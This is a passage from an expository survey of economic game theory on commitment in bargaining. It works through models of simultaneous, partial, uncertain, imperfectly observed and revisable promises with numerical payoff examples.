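Hamilton and Slutsky set the equal outcome aside, arguing that a firm would do at least as well by waiting. But van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, point out that this holds only if both firms are sure that they will each produce 20 units if both wait. If the rival might then produce too much by mistake, committing to 20 units early can be better. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to take the equal outcome seriously. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To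 commit or not to commit*, often observed it and hardly ever saw one firm lead and the other follow.

The 1993 analysis also shows that, in games more generally, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises survives when both players can choose their timing, because each player can commit to the equilibrium action or choose it later if both wait. Under a mild technical condition, a mixed equilibrium survives only if neither player could do better by moving first. The mixed equilibrium in the ten-dollar game fails this test, because each player expects $3.20 from it and would get $8 by moving first. Simultaneous promises therefore preserve both unequal equilibria but replace the only equilibrium that treated the players alike with a worse one.

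In 1991, Robert Rosenthal suggested a stricter test, which rejects any equilibrium that a player could improve on by moving first. All three equilibria of the ten-dollar game fail it. Van Damme and Hurkens object that the test assumes only one player has the opportunity to move first. When both do, each may hold back for fear that the other will commit at the same time, so the old equilibrium may survive.

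They also give an example in which promises help. Two players get 2 each if both choose one action, 1 each if both choose another, and nothing if their choices differ. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each expects 2/3. With one promise round, each expects 14/15 in the equilibrium where they randomise over all their options. Here a player who waits can match whatever the other has chosen, which benefits both. Simultaneous promises harm the players in the ten-dollar game because the two want to commit to incompatible things.

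If the players differ, there may be a reason to expect a particular one to lead. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) apply risk dominance, a criterion that selects the equilibrium that is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose one of two firms has a production cost of 6 per unit and the other has none. If each can only commit to its own leader quantity or wait, the firm without costs should commit if the chance of its rival committing is below 21%, while the firm with costs should commit only if that chance is below 15%. Committing is riskier for the less efficient firm, so it waits and the more efficient one leads. van Damme and Hurkens prove that the same firm leads when both can commit to any quantity. The criterion does not select a leader when the players are identical, because committing is equally risky for both.

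### Promises that leave some choice open

So far, players could only commit to one action or leave all their actions open. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, find that such promises achieve little when made simultaneously. They lead only to the equilibria of the original game and to some of the outcomes that would arise if one player led and the other followed. In the ten-dollar game, the leader-follower outcome of eight dollars for the leader and two for the follower is already an equilibrium of the original game.

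More outcomes are possible if players can rule out some actions and keep a range of others. For instance, a government might promise not to raise a tax above some level and choose the exact rate later. In the model, both players choose their ranges simultaneously, see each other's choice, and then each pick an action from their own range. Bade and colleagues prove that any outcome the players can reach this way, they can also reach with a simple pair of promises, in which one player commits to a single action and the other rules out everything above, or everything below, the best reply to that action.

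If the two firms that compete on price choose at the same time, each charges about $91 and earns $8,264. Suppose instead that the first firm commits to a price of exactly $100, while the second commits to charging no more than $95, its best reply to $100. The first firm then earns $8,550 and the second $9,025.

Neither firm would want to change its promise. The second is already giving its best reply to a fixed price. The first would lose by fixing a lower price, because the second would lower its own price in response. It would also lose by fixing a higher price, because the second firm's cap prevents that firm from raising its price too. This is why a firm that could fix its price exactly may prefer to set only a limit. Reviewing this line of work in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) write that players keep several actions available so that they can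 credibly threaten anyone who deviates.

The improvement is small. If both firms charged $500, each would earn $25,000, but no pair of these promises can sustain that because either firm would want to undercut the other. Bade and colleagues show that such inefficiency is typical when payoffs vary smoothly with the players' actions. They also show that, in many games, partial promises can help both players only if some leader–follower outcome already does. Price competition meets this condition, but output competition does not, since the follower earns 225 instead of 400.

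These theorems concern actions that vary continuously, such as prices or tax rates, and payoffs that rise to a single peak and then fall as a player changes her own action. Bade and colleagues say their theory does not cover finite games in which players may randomise, so it does not apply directly to the ten-dollar game. Each player in that game has only two actions, so ruling out one commits her to the other and a partial promise is impossible.

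Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, works out the possible equilibrium payoffs for a broader class of games in which players can begin by giving up some of their strategies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, for example, the power to commit can lead to an efficient outcome. But Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, explains that any equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomises remains possible, since both players can commit to exactly the actions it requires. In the ten-dollar game, the first player could commit to insisting and the second to yielding. The second player would gain nothing by keeping his options open, because the first player's choice is already fixed.

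Whether more rounds of promises help depends on the game. In the continuous setting of Bade and colleagues, the players can reach the same outcomes in one round as in many. Ishii shows that this does not hold for all finite games, using an example in which each player has five actions. The game's only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. One round of promises, if nobody randomises, adds an outcome that gives each player 2. With four rounds, the players can reach payoffs of 9 and 10 by taking turns to give up tempting actions, each doing so only after the other's previous concession has made it safe.

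Another example, from the 1993 analysis by van Damme and Hurkens, shows how an extra round can transfer the advantage from one player to the other. Here it is with a payoff of 2 in the bottom-right corner:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

Without promises, the first player chooses bottom, the second chooses right, and they get 1 and 2. With one promise round, she commits to top and he replies with left, which gives her 2 and him 1. With two rounds, she can wait because she expects to commit in the second. He foresees this and commits to right in the first, so they get 1 and 2 again. The prediction depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, so it would be hard to apply to a real negotiation, where people rarely know how many chances to commit they have left.

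### Simultaneous promises in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is different because the proposer makes her offer after the promises. In Chlaß and Miettinen's version, the players divide twelve euros, and an impasse gives the proposer two euros and the responder nothing. Both players now commit at the same moment to the smallest share they will take. The proposer then sees the responder's commitment and makes an offer. If the two commitments leave any money unclaimed, she can keep it, since the responder will accept exactly the share he committed to. For example, a proposer who commits to seven euros and meets a responder who has committed to three ends up with nine.

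Many divisions are equilibria of this game. Suppose she commits to seven euros and he to five. If either asked for more, the commitments would be incompatible. If he asked for less, he would get less, and she would gain nothing by lowering her own demand. The same argument works for any two commitments that add up to twelve, provided hers is at least two. Both players demanding all twelve euros is also an equilibrium, though a wasteful one, because neither can avoid an impasse by changing only their own demand.

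However, committing never helps the proposer. The table compares what she gets by committing to seven euros with what she gets by waiting.

| Responder's commitment | Proposer gets by committing to €7 | Proposer gets by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| €4 | €8 | €8 |
| €5 | €7 | €7 |
| €6 | €2 | €6 |
| €10 | €2 | €2 |

For the proposer, waiting *weakly dominates* committing, because it is at least as good whatever the responder does and sometimes much better. Her commitment could help her only by persuading him to ask for less, but he chooses before he can see it. A standard refinement discards equilibria in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy, because even a slight doubt about the other player's choice would be a reason to switch. If the responder therefore expects her to wait, he is in the same position as when only he could promise, so he commits to ten euros and leaves her with two.

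This argument is weaker than it may seem. A proposer who is certain that the responder has committed to five euros loses nothing by committing to seven, and committing to five is sensible for a responder who is certain that she has committed to seven. The refinement excludes this outcome by ruling out such certainty, but a strong custom, such as an equal split, might create it. Many proposers in the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen did commit.

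Still, the two players in the ultimatum game have different incentives to commit. The responder expects nothing if he waits, so he has every reason to commit, while the proposer can safely wait because she will collect whatever he leaves. In the ten-dollar game with a fallback of $3.20, by contrast, both players have something to gain and something to lose by committing.

Changing that fallback produces the same reversal as in the ultimatum game. Suppose that, by custom, the first player insists and the second yields if neither has promised anything. If the second player waits, the first player gets eight dollars whether or not she commits. If he commits, she gets two dollars by waiting and nothing by committing, so waiting weakly dominates committing for her. If he expects her to wait, he commits and takes the eight dollars, so the custom that gave her the larger share when nobody could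 promise now leaves her with two.

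## What if a promise may fail to bind or to be seen?

On 15 May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues in its talks with the euro-zone countries and the International Monetary Fund. On 13 July, he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that crossed almost all of his "red lines". In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a government would keep announcing limits that most observers did not expect it to respect.

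Many real promises are uncertain in this way. A negotiator who stakes her reputation on a demand cannot be sure the people whose opinion matters to her will be watching if she gives way. A court may refuse to enforce the penalty in her contract, or new facts may give her a respectable excuse. Because she may be free to yield, her opponent has a reason to stand firm that he did not have when commitments were certain.

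### An uncertain cost of backing down

The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a sum. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to her demand or backs down and accepts what the other has left her. Backing down has a cost. Each player learns her own cost only after making her demand, and does not learn the other's. If both costs are too high, neither player backs down and they reach an impasse, although both are rational and would have preferred a deal.

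*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) solves a simple version. With probability *q*, backing down would cost a player more than the whole sum, so she is bound to her demand. Otherwise, backing down costs her nothing. If both players back down, each takes what the other offered plus half of what remains. In one equilibrium, each player demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2. If they are dividing ten dollars and *q* is 0.2, each demands six.

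| Who is bound | Probability | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | $5 | $5 |
| Only the first | 16% | $6 | $4 |
| Only the second | 16% | $4 | $6 |
| Both | 4% | $0 | $0 |

Each player expects $4.80, so both would prefer a certain five dollars. But if both planned to demand five, either could gain by demanding six. She would get an extra dollar in the 16% of cases where only she is bound and an extra 50 cents in the 64% where neither is, for an average gain of 48 cents. That exceeds the average loss of 20 cents from losing five dollars in the 4% of cases where both are bound.

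The demands stop at six dollars because an unbound opponent would respond to a larger one by sticking to his own demand, even with no cost of backing down. When both players demand six, he expects $4.80 either way: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 if he backs down, and 0.8 × 6 if he sticks.

This kind of equilibrium exists for every *q* between zero and one, and its chance of impasse is *q*². Dutta also proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse if *q* is below one half. Crawford found that equilibria without impasse typically exist when promises are more likely to hold. Stronger promises make impasse far more likely if both players overreach, which can deter them from doing so. With a *q* of 0.8, a player who raised her demand above five dollars would meet an impasse 64% of the time, so she has good reason to keep to an equal split.

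### When both players try for everything

Crawford's players have private information, since neither knows the other's cost of backing down. In 2008, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed that an impasse can be unavoidable even without such secrets. In their model, each player either waits or pays a small cost to try to commit to a share of her choice. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, describes the rules that follow:

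- If neither player is bound, they divide the sum in a way that both know in advance. Here, they split it equally.
- If only one is bound, the other can take what her demand leaves.
- If both are bound and their demands exceed the sum, neither gets anything. If the demands are compatible, each gets at least what he or she demanded.

Suppose first that attempts always succeed, the sum is ten dollars, and an attempt costs ten cents. Ellingsen and Miettinen use *iterated strict dominance*, which deletes every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, then repeats the test on those that remain. Pei (2025) sets out the two steps in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*.

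First, committing to five dollars or less is always worse than waiting. A player who waits gets five dollars if the other player also waits, and otherwise gets whatever the other leaves. Committing to five dollars or less cannot improve on either result, and it costs ten cents.

This leaves only waiting and commitments to more than five dollars, any two of which are incompatible. A player who commits to eight dollars gets eight if the other waits and nothing if he commits. She would do better to commit to all ten dollars with probability 0.8 and wait otherwise. Before costs, that earns her 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = $9 against a player who waits. Against a player who commits, she pays the ten cents only 80% of the time. A similar mixture beats every other demand between five and ten dollars, which leaves this game:

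| | Second player demands all | Second player waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First player demands all** | −0.10, −0.10 | 9.90, 0 |
| **First player waits** | 0, 9.90 | 5, 5 |

This is a harsh form of Chicken, because the concession payoff is zero. In two of its three equilibria, one player takes everything. In the third, each player commits 98% of the time and expects to end up with ten cents, and they reach an impasse 96% of the time. A lower cost of committing would make an impasse even more likely. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), an earlier version of the work, concluded that the only real alternative to costly conflict was for one party to have much more authority than the other.

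The ten-cent cost rules out compromise. If committing were free, both players committing to five dollars would be an equilibrium, even though waiting would weakly dominate that commitment. Any positive cost makes waiting strictly better than committing to five dollars.

Now suppose each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability *q*, independently of the other, and a player whose attempt fails is as free to choose as one who waited. The players are dividing a sum of 1, and the opponent tries to commit to demanding all of it.

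- Waiting pays 1/2 if his attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds, so it is worth (1 − *q*)/2.
- Trying for everything also pays nothing if his attempt succeeds. If his fails, she gets 1 with probability *q* and 1/2 otherwise, which averages (1 + *q*)/2. Trying is therefore worth (1 − *q*)(1 + *q*)/2 before costs.

When *q* is 0.8, she gets 0.10 on average by waiting and 0.18 by trying, before subtracting the cost of an attempt. If his attempt succeeds, she gets nothing either way, so her choice matters only when it fails. He is then free to yield, and she does better if she is bound. She should therefore try as long as an attempt costs less than *q*(1 − *q*)/2, which is 0.08 here. If attempts always succeed, trying gains her nothing, so even a tiny cost is a reason to wait.

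The same reasoning rules out smaller demands. A player who successfully commits to a demand earns something only if the opponent is not committed, and then the largest demand earns the most. Both players therefore try to commit to demanding the whole sum, and they reach an impasse if both succeed, which happens with probability *q*². The next table shows the results before costs when the sum is ten dollars and the opponent tries to commit to demanding all of it.

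| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Waiting pays | Trying pays | Chance of impasse if both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.00 | $4.80 | 4% |
| 50% | $2.50 | $3.75 | 25% |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1.80 | 64% |
| 99% | $0.05 | $0.10 | 98% |

The possibility of failure has turned Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. When each attempt to commit has an 80% chance of success, trying against a player who waits pays nine dollars, compared with five for waiting too. Trying is better whatever the other player does, although both would be better off if both waited. There is no longer an equilibrium in which one player commits and the other gives way. One player still ends up with everything 32% of the time, but only by luck, when one attempt succeeds and the other fails.

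This prediction follows from deleting bad strategies, so the players don't need to expect the same equilibrium. But it depends on letting them demand the whole sum. If they could demand only eight dollars, as in the ten-dollar game, a player who waited would still get two dollars when the other's attempt succeeded. With an equal split as the fallback, a player would then gain by answering one attempt with another only if attempts succeeded less than 60% of the time. Above 60%, the game would still be Chicken, and the unequal equilibria would remain.

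The chance of impasse approaches 100% only if attempts to commit almost never fail and cost almost nothing. Miettinen considers such nearly perfect commitment implausible, just as unlikely as perfect commitment.

### When a greedy demand strengthens the other side

Dutta criticises Ellingsen and Miettinen for fixing in advance the chance that a promise holds. In their model, a player whose promise fails has to give up her demand even if the other player is giving up his. If she could choose, she would rather stick to her demand once she knew that he was about to concede. The chance that a promise holds also does not depend on the demands, although a player who is offered one dollar has less reason to back down than one who is offered four.

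Dutta's own model lets the cost of backing down take any value from zero to more than the whole sum. After making their demands, both players learn the costs almost exactly. One of Dutta's examples is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides announced their demands, nobody knew which side the public would favour. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would lose more by retreating than the government would, and the government eventually backed down.

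Suppose that backing down costs either player *k* dollars, and that the first player has demanded seven dollars and the second six. If the other sticks, backing down gives her 4 − *k* dollars and him 3 − *k*. If *k* is between three and four, he will not back down, so she should. If *k* is a little below three, either could concede. But neither knows *k* exactly, and each must allow that the other may have seen a slightly higher figure. Dutta shows that, because of this doubt, the player with the clearly larger demand also gives way at lower costs.

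Each player then wants to make the smaller demand, and no equilibrium involves an impasse. If the two costs are independent, Dutta gets the same result as long as high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. An equal split is then also an equilibrium.

In models that Abhinay Muthoo published in the 1990s, the players know before making any demands what each would lose by backing down, and this loss rises with the size of the concession. They reach an efficient agreement, and a player who would lose more by backing down gets a larger share. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) derives a similar result from a simpler game in which players with incompatible demands can only stick to their own demand or accept the other's.

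Suppose two players are dividing ten dollars, and backing down costs each of them one dollar for every dollar conceded. They are about to settle on nine dollars for the first player and one for the second. The second player can do better by demanding $2.50, which takes their combined demands $1.50 over the total. The first player's demand for nine dollars has committed him to standing firm, because if he backed down he would get only one dollar and pay $1.50, which is worse than an impasse. If she backs down, she gets $7.50 and pays $1.50, which is much better than an impasse, so she will give way.

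This rules out very unequal divisions. In the example, the first player can get anything from $3.33 to $6.67 in equilibrium. If her cost rises to $3 for every dollar conceded and his stays at $1, she can get between $6 and $8. As both costs increase in the same proportion, the range narrows to a single division, with $7.50 for her and $2.50 for him. There is no impasse, because both players can work out in advance who would back down from any pair of incompatible demands.

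### Promises that almost never hold

Tatur considers players like the Greek government, whose attempts to commit rarely succeed. Each player proposes a price and may try to commit to it. If the proposals are incompatible, a player who is not bound can insist on their own proposal or compromise. If both compromise, they settle somewhere between the two. As the chance that a promise holds falls towards zero, the settlement approaches the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the players' gains in utility. If the players are equally skilled hagglers who care only about money and are equally likely to be bound, that solution is an equal split.

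The players open with slightly incompatible proposals and then almost always compromise. Tatur's example is a 2015 German pay negotiation in which the metalworkers' union asked for 5.5%, the employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%. The relative strength of the promises still matters when both are very weak. If one player's promises are three times as likely to bind as the other's, her share of ten dollars approaches $7.50. A government may gain from drawing red lines that it will probably cross, because the final compromise depends on where each side started.

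An impasse also becomes rare in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model when promises are weak. If each player's attempt to make a binding promise succeeds 5% of the time, both succeed in only 0.25% of cases. But unbound players there return to a division fixed in advance, however much they demanded, so a large demand does not affect the compromise or make an unbound opponent more stubborn. In Tatur's model, the compromise depends on the players' proposals, and players can refuse it. This keeps their proposals moderate and also determines who gets what.

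Pei finds another way that demands can become moderate again. Two players bargain repeatedly, and the last division they reached becomes the fallback if both wait. When the players are patient and commitments cost little, in some equilibria both commit to half of the sum in almost every period. If the fallback changed only for reasons outside the players' control, they would again commit to everything or nothing.

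### When the other player sees the promise imperfectly

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, each player chooses before seeing what the other has tried to commit to. Miettinen reports that Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019) removed the risk of impasse by letting one player see the other's attempt, including the exact amount demanded, before deciding whether to make his own. He does not need to know whether the other player's attempt succeeded.

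With $10 to divide and an 80% chance of success, the first player should try to commit to $8.75. This leaves the second player $1.25, just enough to make him wait. If he tried for everything and succeeded, he would gain $5 in the 20% of cases where her attempt had failed and lose $1.25 in the 80% where it had succeeded, so he would break even before costs. On average, she gets $8 and he gets $2, the same as when one player insists and the other yields in the ten-dollar game.

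A visible attempt can therefore restore the first-mover advantage and avoid an impasse. But Miettinen notes that the severe inefficiency returns if the second player sees the amount with even a little noise. The reason is Bagwell's (1995) finding, in *Commitment and observability in games*, that slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first-mover advantage. Conitzer illustrates this with a small example in which committing to down raises the first player's payoff from 1 to 2.

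| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the second player sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If he is certain that the first player will play down, he will assume he is mistaken whenever he sees up, and still reply with right. Knowing this, she would switch to up and get 3, so committing to down is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is up and left, which gives her 1, the same as if he could not see her move.

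The argument requires him to be certain of her move before he looks. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) show in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original first-mover outcome when the noise is small. In this example, she plays down 99% of the time and up 1%. When he sees up, the observation is equally likely to be correct or mistaken, so he is willing to randomise and replies with right about 49% of the time. When he sees down, he always replies with right. Her expected payoff is 1.99, almost the same as with perfect observation.

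Noise has a different effect in the ten-dollar game, because a player who expects the other to yield wants to insist anyway. If the second player is sure that the first has bound herself to insist, he yields whatever he sees, so she does best to insist. But the opposite outcome is now an equilibrium too. If he is sure that she will yield, he treats any sign of a commitment to insist as a mistake and insists himself, so she does better to yield. The eight-dollar outcome is therefore still possible, but she can no longer guarantee it by moving first. This holds only if every sign of a commitment could be a mistake. If she could show proof that only a bound player could produce, he would still have to yield.

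A small cost of observing the first player's move can undermine commitment as much as noise can. If the second player is certain what the first has done, he has no reason to pay to check, and she can then change her move without his knowing. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games such a cost gives the players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the first player's move were unobservable. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's example, in which the quality of the second player's information varied. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

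### Claims that the responder cannot see clearly

Imperfect observation can also cause an impasse in the ultimatum game. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022), one player claims part of a sum, and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or rejecting it. The first player can claim more than the whole sum, and accepting such a claim would leave the responder worse off than an impasse. One of Wolitzky's examples is China's construction of military installations on disputed islands, where the United States must decide whether and when to respond.

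If the responder accepted every claim, the claimant would claim more than the whole sum, and the responder would do better to reject. So he must sometimes reject, even in the best equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the claimant claims exactly the whole sum, and the responder accepts if his signal is below a cutoff. He is willing to follow this rule because he gets nothing either way, and the risk of rejection stops her from claiming more. If the errors in his signal follow a normal distribution, the chance of agreement is 38% when their standard deviation equals the whole sum and about 70% when it is half that. The chance approaches 100% as the errors disappear.

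Both players would gain if the claimant could take slightly less and prove it. Saying so does not help, because she would say the same after making a larger claim. Perfectly visible cash payments can solve the problem, but only if they can be large enough to cover the most that the claimant might take unseen.

In a repeated game, a sufficiently informative signal can deter aggressive claims if both players see it. The responder can set a visible limit, and if a signal crosses it and he does nothing, both know deterrence has failed. Wolitzky finds that when only the responder sees the signal, a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can keep the chance of rejection very low.

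Wolitzky also lets the players take turns making claims. In the equilibria he studies, a player does better when her opponent sees her claims more clearly and when she sees his less clearly. A firm might therefore benefit from skilled lawyers who write clear offers and a chief executive known to be too busy to read the replies.

### Groups that need everyone's consent

With more than two players, the danger of incompatible promises depends on how many players must agree. *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) models three or more players dividing a sum. At the start of each round, every player can declare a minimum share, and each declaration becomes binding with the same fixed probability. One player, chosen at random, then proposes a division. If too few players accept, a new round begins. Declarations last only one round, so incompatible ones cause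 delay rather than a permanent impasse, but delay still hurts the players because they are impatient.

If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which all the players make the most aggressive declarations possible. Each is betting that everyone else's declaration will fail, so they agree only in a round where at most one declaration binds. If declarations bind half the time, three players have a 50% chance of agreeing in any round, while ten players have about a 1% chance.

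More moderate declarations form an equilibrium only if they are likely enough to bind. A declaration that fails to bind leaves money for others to claim, so if failures are common, at least one player will ask for more in the hope of getting it. Miettinen and Vanberg find that moderation requires more reliable declarations in larger groups. They connect this to the European Union, where officials have proposed replacing unanimity with qualified majorities in more areas as membership has grown.

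The delay disappears if the group can act without unanimous consent, even if it needs all but one of the votes. The proposer then leaves out whoever demands the most, so each player has a reason to demand slightly less than the others. Two bargainers cannot restrain each other in this way, because neither can make a deal without the other.

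## What if promises can be made or changed at any time?

In every model so far, players can make promises only at fixed times. Real negotiators can usually bind themselves whenever they like, but the meaning of "at any time" depends on whether they can also take a promise back.

If promises can't be taken back, the players race to promise first. Suppose that on any day in the month before the ten-dollar game, each player can commit to insisting. If one plans to commit on the tenth, the other should commit on the ninth, and so on back to the first day. On that day they face much the same problem as players with many rounds of simultaneous promises, who expect only about two dollars each when they randomise.

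If the players can revise their promises, speaking first gives little advantage by itself. The outcome depends on when backing down becomes worse for each player than holding firm. Bizzotto and colleagues sort models of this kind by whether players can revise at fixed times, at random times or by accepting a penalty. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) illustrates the random kind with eBay bidders, who can change their bids until the auction closes, and traders, who can change their orders until the market opens. Players can't predict when they will be able to revise, and they become bound as the probability of another chance before the deadline falls to zero.

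### Announcements that become expensive to change

In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav (2008) let players change their plans as often as they wish, with a penalty for each change that grows over time. They wanted to explain who gets to commit first instead of assuming it. One of their examples is the contest between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large airliner. Both firms invested in the project and could have committed to it, but Boeing withdrew and Airbus launched the A380.

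In the model, two players must each choose an action by a known deadline. Until then, they take turns announcing what they intend to do, at very short intervals. A first announcement is free. Changing it costs almost nothing early on, but the cost rises until, near the deadline, it exceeds anything a player could gain. Each player receives the payoff from the final announcements, minus the cost of any changes they made. Announcements are therefore close to cheap talk early on and become binding promises near the deadline.

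Caruana and Einav illustrate this with an example of an established firm that can fight a newcomer. If a firm changes its announcement at time *t*, that lowers its payoff by *t*, and the deadline is *t* = 20. Each cell lists the established firm's payoff first.

| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Established firm fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Established firm does not fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

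If each firm made a single irrevocable choice, the outcome would depend on which firm chose first. If the newcomer chose first, it would enter, the established firm would not fight, and they would get 5 and 3. If the established firm chose first, it would choose to fight, the newcomer would stay out, and they would get 10 and 0.

With revisable announcements, the solution comes from working backwards through three critical times:

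- **After *t* = 10**, nobody changes anything. The largest gain from any change is 10, which the newcomer gets by leaving a market where the established firm is fighting.
- **Between *t* = 5 and *t* = 10**, a newcomer that faces a fight still leaves, and does so at once because waiting costs more. Every other change is too expensive.
- **Just before *t* = 5**, an established firm that has tolerated the newcomer can profitably start a fight. It pays almost 5, the newcomer leaves, and its payoff rises from 5 to 10. The newcomer foresees this and leaves before the fight starts, so it has no reason to enter earlier either.
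- **Before *t* = 2**, an established firm that is fighting an absent newcomer stops, because that raises its payoff from 10 to 12. It can still resume the fight if the newcomer enters.

The newcomer therefore stays out from the beginning and the established firm never fights. The established firm gets 12, the newcomer gets 0, and neither pays for any changes. The established firm does better than it would by making the first irrevocable choice, because it can deter entry without committing itself to a fight.

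The established firm prevails because it would win a fight if the newcomer entered. Each would want the other to back down, and the winner would be whichever could commit to its position first. The established firm would gain 3 by ending the fight, so it can't profitably retreat after *t* = 3. The newcomer would gain 10 by leaving, so it can retreat until *t* = 10 and has to give way. If the newcomer lost 2 instead of 10 in a fight, it would be unable to retreat profitably after *t* = 2, while the established firm still could. The newcomer would then enter, and they would get 5 and 3. Boeing was like the firm with more to gain by retreating, since another very large airliner would have hurt sales of its own 747.

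### The ten-dollar game with unequal stakes

The same method solves the ten-dollar game once the players' payoffs differ. Suppose that player A's concession payoff is one dollar, perhaps because she would have to pay a dollar in fees, while player B's is still two. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **A yields** | 1, 8 | 5, 5 |

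Changing an announcement costs *t* dollars at time *t*, the deadline is *t* = 10, and the players take turns every hundredth of a unit of time. Suppose both are insisting. Working backwards:

- After *t* = 2, neither yields. It would gain B two dollars and A one, and it costs more than two, so they end in an impasse.
- Between *t* = 1 and *t* = 2, A still does not yield, since she would pay more than a dollar to gain one. B does, because two dollars is more than the cost. He yields at his first opportunity, since the cost keeps rising.
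- Before *t* = 1, either could afford to yield. But A knows that B will give way if she holds out until *t* = 1, so she holds out. B knows this too, and he yields immediately.

B cannot escape by insisting while A is yielding. Until shortly before *t* = 2, A could respond by insisting too, and B would then have to back down. A would get 8 − *t* dollars, far more than the one dollar she would get by letting B win.

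A therefore insists from the start, B yields from the start, and they get eight dollars and two dollars without paying for any changes. It makes no difference who speaks first. If B opens by insisting, A insists as well, and he has to pay to retreat. (If both were still yielding between *t* = 2 and *t* = 3, whoever moved next would switch to insisting, so the order would matter. Play never gets there.)

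A wins because conceding is worth less to her than to B. B would lose more than A by ending in an impasse instead of giving way, so he remains able to retreat for longer than she does, and A can count on him to retreat.

If yielding were worth two dollars to both players, they would become stuck at the same moment, and the result would depend on who had the last turn before *t* = 2. Suppose A's last turn is at 1.98 and B's is at 1.99. If both are still insisting at 1.99, B can gain a cent by yielding. A expects that, so she does not yield at 1.98, and B does best to yield at the outset. Having what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid the crash costs B six dollars. If A had the last turn, she would lose instead. More frequent turns would not change this, because one player would still have the last turn.

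A one-cent difference is enough to remove this dependence. If yielding is worth $1.99 to A and $2 to B, then A wins as long as B has a turn between *t* = 1.99 and *t* = 2.

A player can also gain by making her own changes more expensive. Suppose yielding is worth two dollars to both players, but each change costs A twice as much as it costs B. A is then stuck from *t* = 1 and B only from *t* = 2, so A prevails. Caruana and Einav show that if both players face the same costs, how steeply those costs rise does not matter. A steeper rise brings both critical times forward without changing which comes first.

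### When the order of moves does not matter

Their main theorem covers almost all games with two players and two actions each. If the turns are frequent enough, the players' strategies are essentially the same whatever the order and exact timing of the turns. The exceptions are ties, such as the symmetric ten-dollar game, and a slight change to the payoffs removes them. The solution divides the time before the deadline into at most eight stages, and within a stage each player always responds to the same pair of announcements in the same way. In actual play, at most one player changes an announcement, and only once.

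That one change can be a deliberate and costly delay, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 13, 3 | 1, 10 |
| **Down** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

The first player gets more from up than from down whatever the second player does. But if she announces up and keeps to it, he chooses right and she gets 1. She does better by starting with down. He would get nothing by choosing right against it, and after *t* = 1 she would not pay to switch to up, so he chooses left. From *t* = 7 he can no longer profitably switch to right, because his payoff would rise by only 7 (from 3 to 10). She then switches to up, pays 7 and ends up with 6. This wasteful delay occurs even though the players know everything about each other, whereas economists often attribute such delays to uncertainty.

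The theorem extends to two players with any finite number of actions, given some further restrictions on the costs. It does not hold in general for three or more players. Suppose a third player could make an announcement that would prompt the first player to make a change she likes and the second to make one she dislikes. Whether she makes it depends on which of them has the next turn, however short the turns are. Caruana and Einav believe that the order of turns is still irrelevant in some important cases with many players, including bargaining and price competition.

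The model also requires payoffs to depend only on the final actions. In a similar model that Lipman and Wang published in 2000, players earn payoffs throughout the game. The first player in the last example would then lose too much by staying on down for a long time, so she would choose up throughout and get 1 in each period.

### Bargaining without a deadline

Many disputes have no deadline for settling. A promise may then stop binding its maker before the dispute ends, and the outcome depends on how long promises last.

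In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) study commitments that lapse at random. Two negotiators can each commit to an offer, and a negotiator whose commitment has lapsed can commit again. The game has a single equilibrium outcome if strategies depend only on the current situation. In that outcome, the negotiators commit to incompatible offers at the start and then wait. The first whose commitment lapses accepts the other's offer.

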